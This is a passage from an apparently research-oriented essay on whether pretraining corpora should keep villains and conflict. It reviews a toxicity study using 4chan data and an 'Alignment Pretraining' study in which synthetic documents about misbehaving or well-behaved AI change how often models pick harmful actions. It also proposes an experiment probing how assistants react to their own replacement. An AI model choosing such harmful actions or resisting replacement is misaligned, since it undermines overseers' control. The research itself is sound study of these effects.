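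Labels for fiction and news would need to name the kind of document rather than call it "bad", since a crime novel can be good. A model could then learn that dismissed employees often take revenge in text labelled as a thriller, but rarely in text labelled as office correspondence. But villains also appear in reviews, fan pages and forum role play, so labelling only the novels would miss many of them. A model given an inbox that reads like a thriller might also follow the thriller plot without any label, much as the adversarial prompts led to toxic text. And a model couldn't learn from a "news" label how many peaceful disputes reporters had ignored.

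### The case for keeping bad characters

An assistant that has never read about con men may fail to recognise a scam. It may also be harder to train an assistant not to behave like a con man if it has no clear representation of one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models for each share and tried several ways of making them less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a standard set of prompts.

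| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, but also made its toxicity easier to remove. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and rose again at higher shares. Strong steering, which produced the score of 2.6, reduced the ability to predict ordinary web text more in the model trained on 4chan posts than in the other model. Weak steering did little damage to either model.

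Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on directions in a model's activations. If a concept is rare in training, the model may store it close to an unrelated concept, and steering against one then disturbs the other. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to every other direction, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model, giving a rare pattern more training data reduced its entanglement. In the language models, simple classifiers could also read toxicity from the activations more accurately after training with 4chan.

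The same comparison included two methods that labelled each pretraining text with its toxicity. They reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0 on the prompts in the table, but on a second set of prompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the untreated C4 model's 31.2.

These results suggest that removing every villain could be a mistake, but they don't show that an ordinary corpus needs more of them. Forum abuse, unlike villainy in fiction, rarely comes with a plot, a motive or someone who judges it, and insults are easier to detect than a plan to betray someone. Researchers already find clear villain features in models trained on ordinary web text, so more examples may no longer help these models.

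### Experiments with text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing bad characters. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000. For two others, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The table shows how often the base models chose the worse of two actions for an AI. The researchers based the added documents on the questions from articles, but not on those from textbooks.

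| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, which again suggests that how a conflict ends matters more than whether the text contains one.

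The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the worse action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had a weaker preference between the actions rather than worse values. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples chose the worse action less often than the unfiltered model did. The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

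These results don't show how stories about human villains like Tom Ripley, or news reports of a stabbing, affect an assistant. All four models were trained on the same stories and news about human wrongdoing, except for documents that the AI filter removed. The questions also asked what an AI would do, so text about AI was unusually relevant. The added documents mixed science fiction and film summaries with research papers, textbooks and news articles, so the results can't separate the effect of fiction from that of nonfiction.

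### An experiment that varies only conflict

None of these studies changes how much conflict a model's fiction and news contain while keeping everything else the same. An experiment to do so could use five versions of one corpus. In each, the text outside fiction and news would be identical, and the fiction and news would have the same length, subjects, dates and reading level. The versions would contain:

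- the usual mix of stories and reports
- mostly passages with little conflict
- mostly passages with severe conflict that ends badly
- mostly passages with severe conflict that people resolve peacefully
- the usual mix, with each document's genre labelled

Sorting text by genre is practical. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) built separate Norwegian training sets of fiction, nonfiction, and nonfiction with newspapers, using a classifier that identified fiction with 98% accuracy. It is harder to match passages by subject while varying the amount of conflict, because a quiet story about a murder trial, for example, is difficult to find. Researchers could have a model rewrite the same stories with different amounts of conflict, but they would have to rewrite the control stories too. Otherwise, the rewriting model's style could cause a difference in the results,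 as it partly did when Vetter and colleagues turned villain pages into training examples.

The researchers would have each base model continue accounts of dismissals and other disputes, some clearly from thrillers and some from personnel files. After giving every model the same post-training, they would test how the resulting assistants handled a rejected request or news of their own replacement. They would also check whether the assistants could still spot a fraud and write a convincing villain. If conflict changed the base models but not the assistants, post-training would be blocking the effect. If the assistants differed too, comparing the two severe-conflict versions would show whether the endings mattered.

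The computing time needed depends on the size of the models. Each of Li and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models took up to 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Training five versions three times each would therefore take up to about 2,900 processor-hours, but models that small would struggle to manage an inbox. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the same 15 training runs would take about 300,000, and even those models were too weak for realistic tests with tools.

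Starting from an existing base model and varying only the last part of pretraining would be cheaper. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples this way. But the base model would already have been trained on many stories about villains, so the experiment could show the effect of adding more stories but not of leaving out the original ones.
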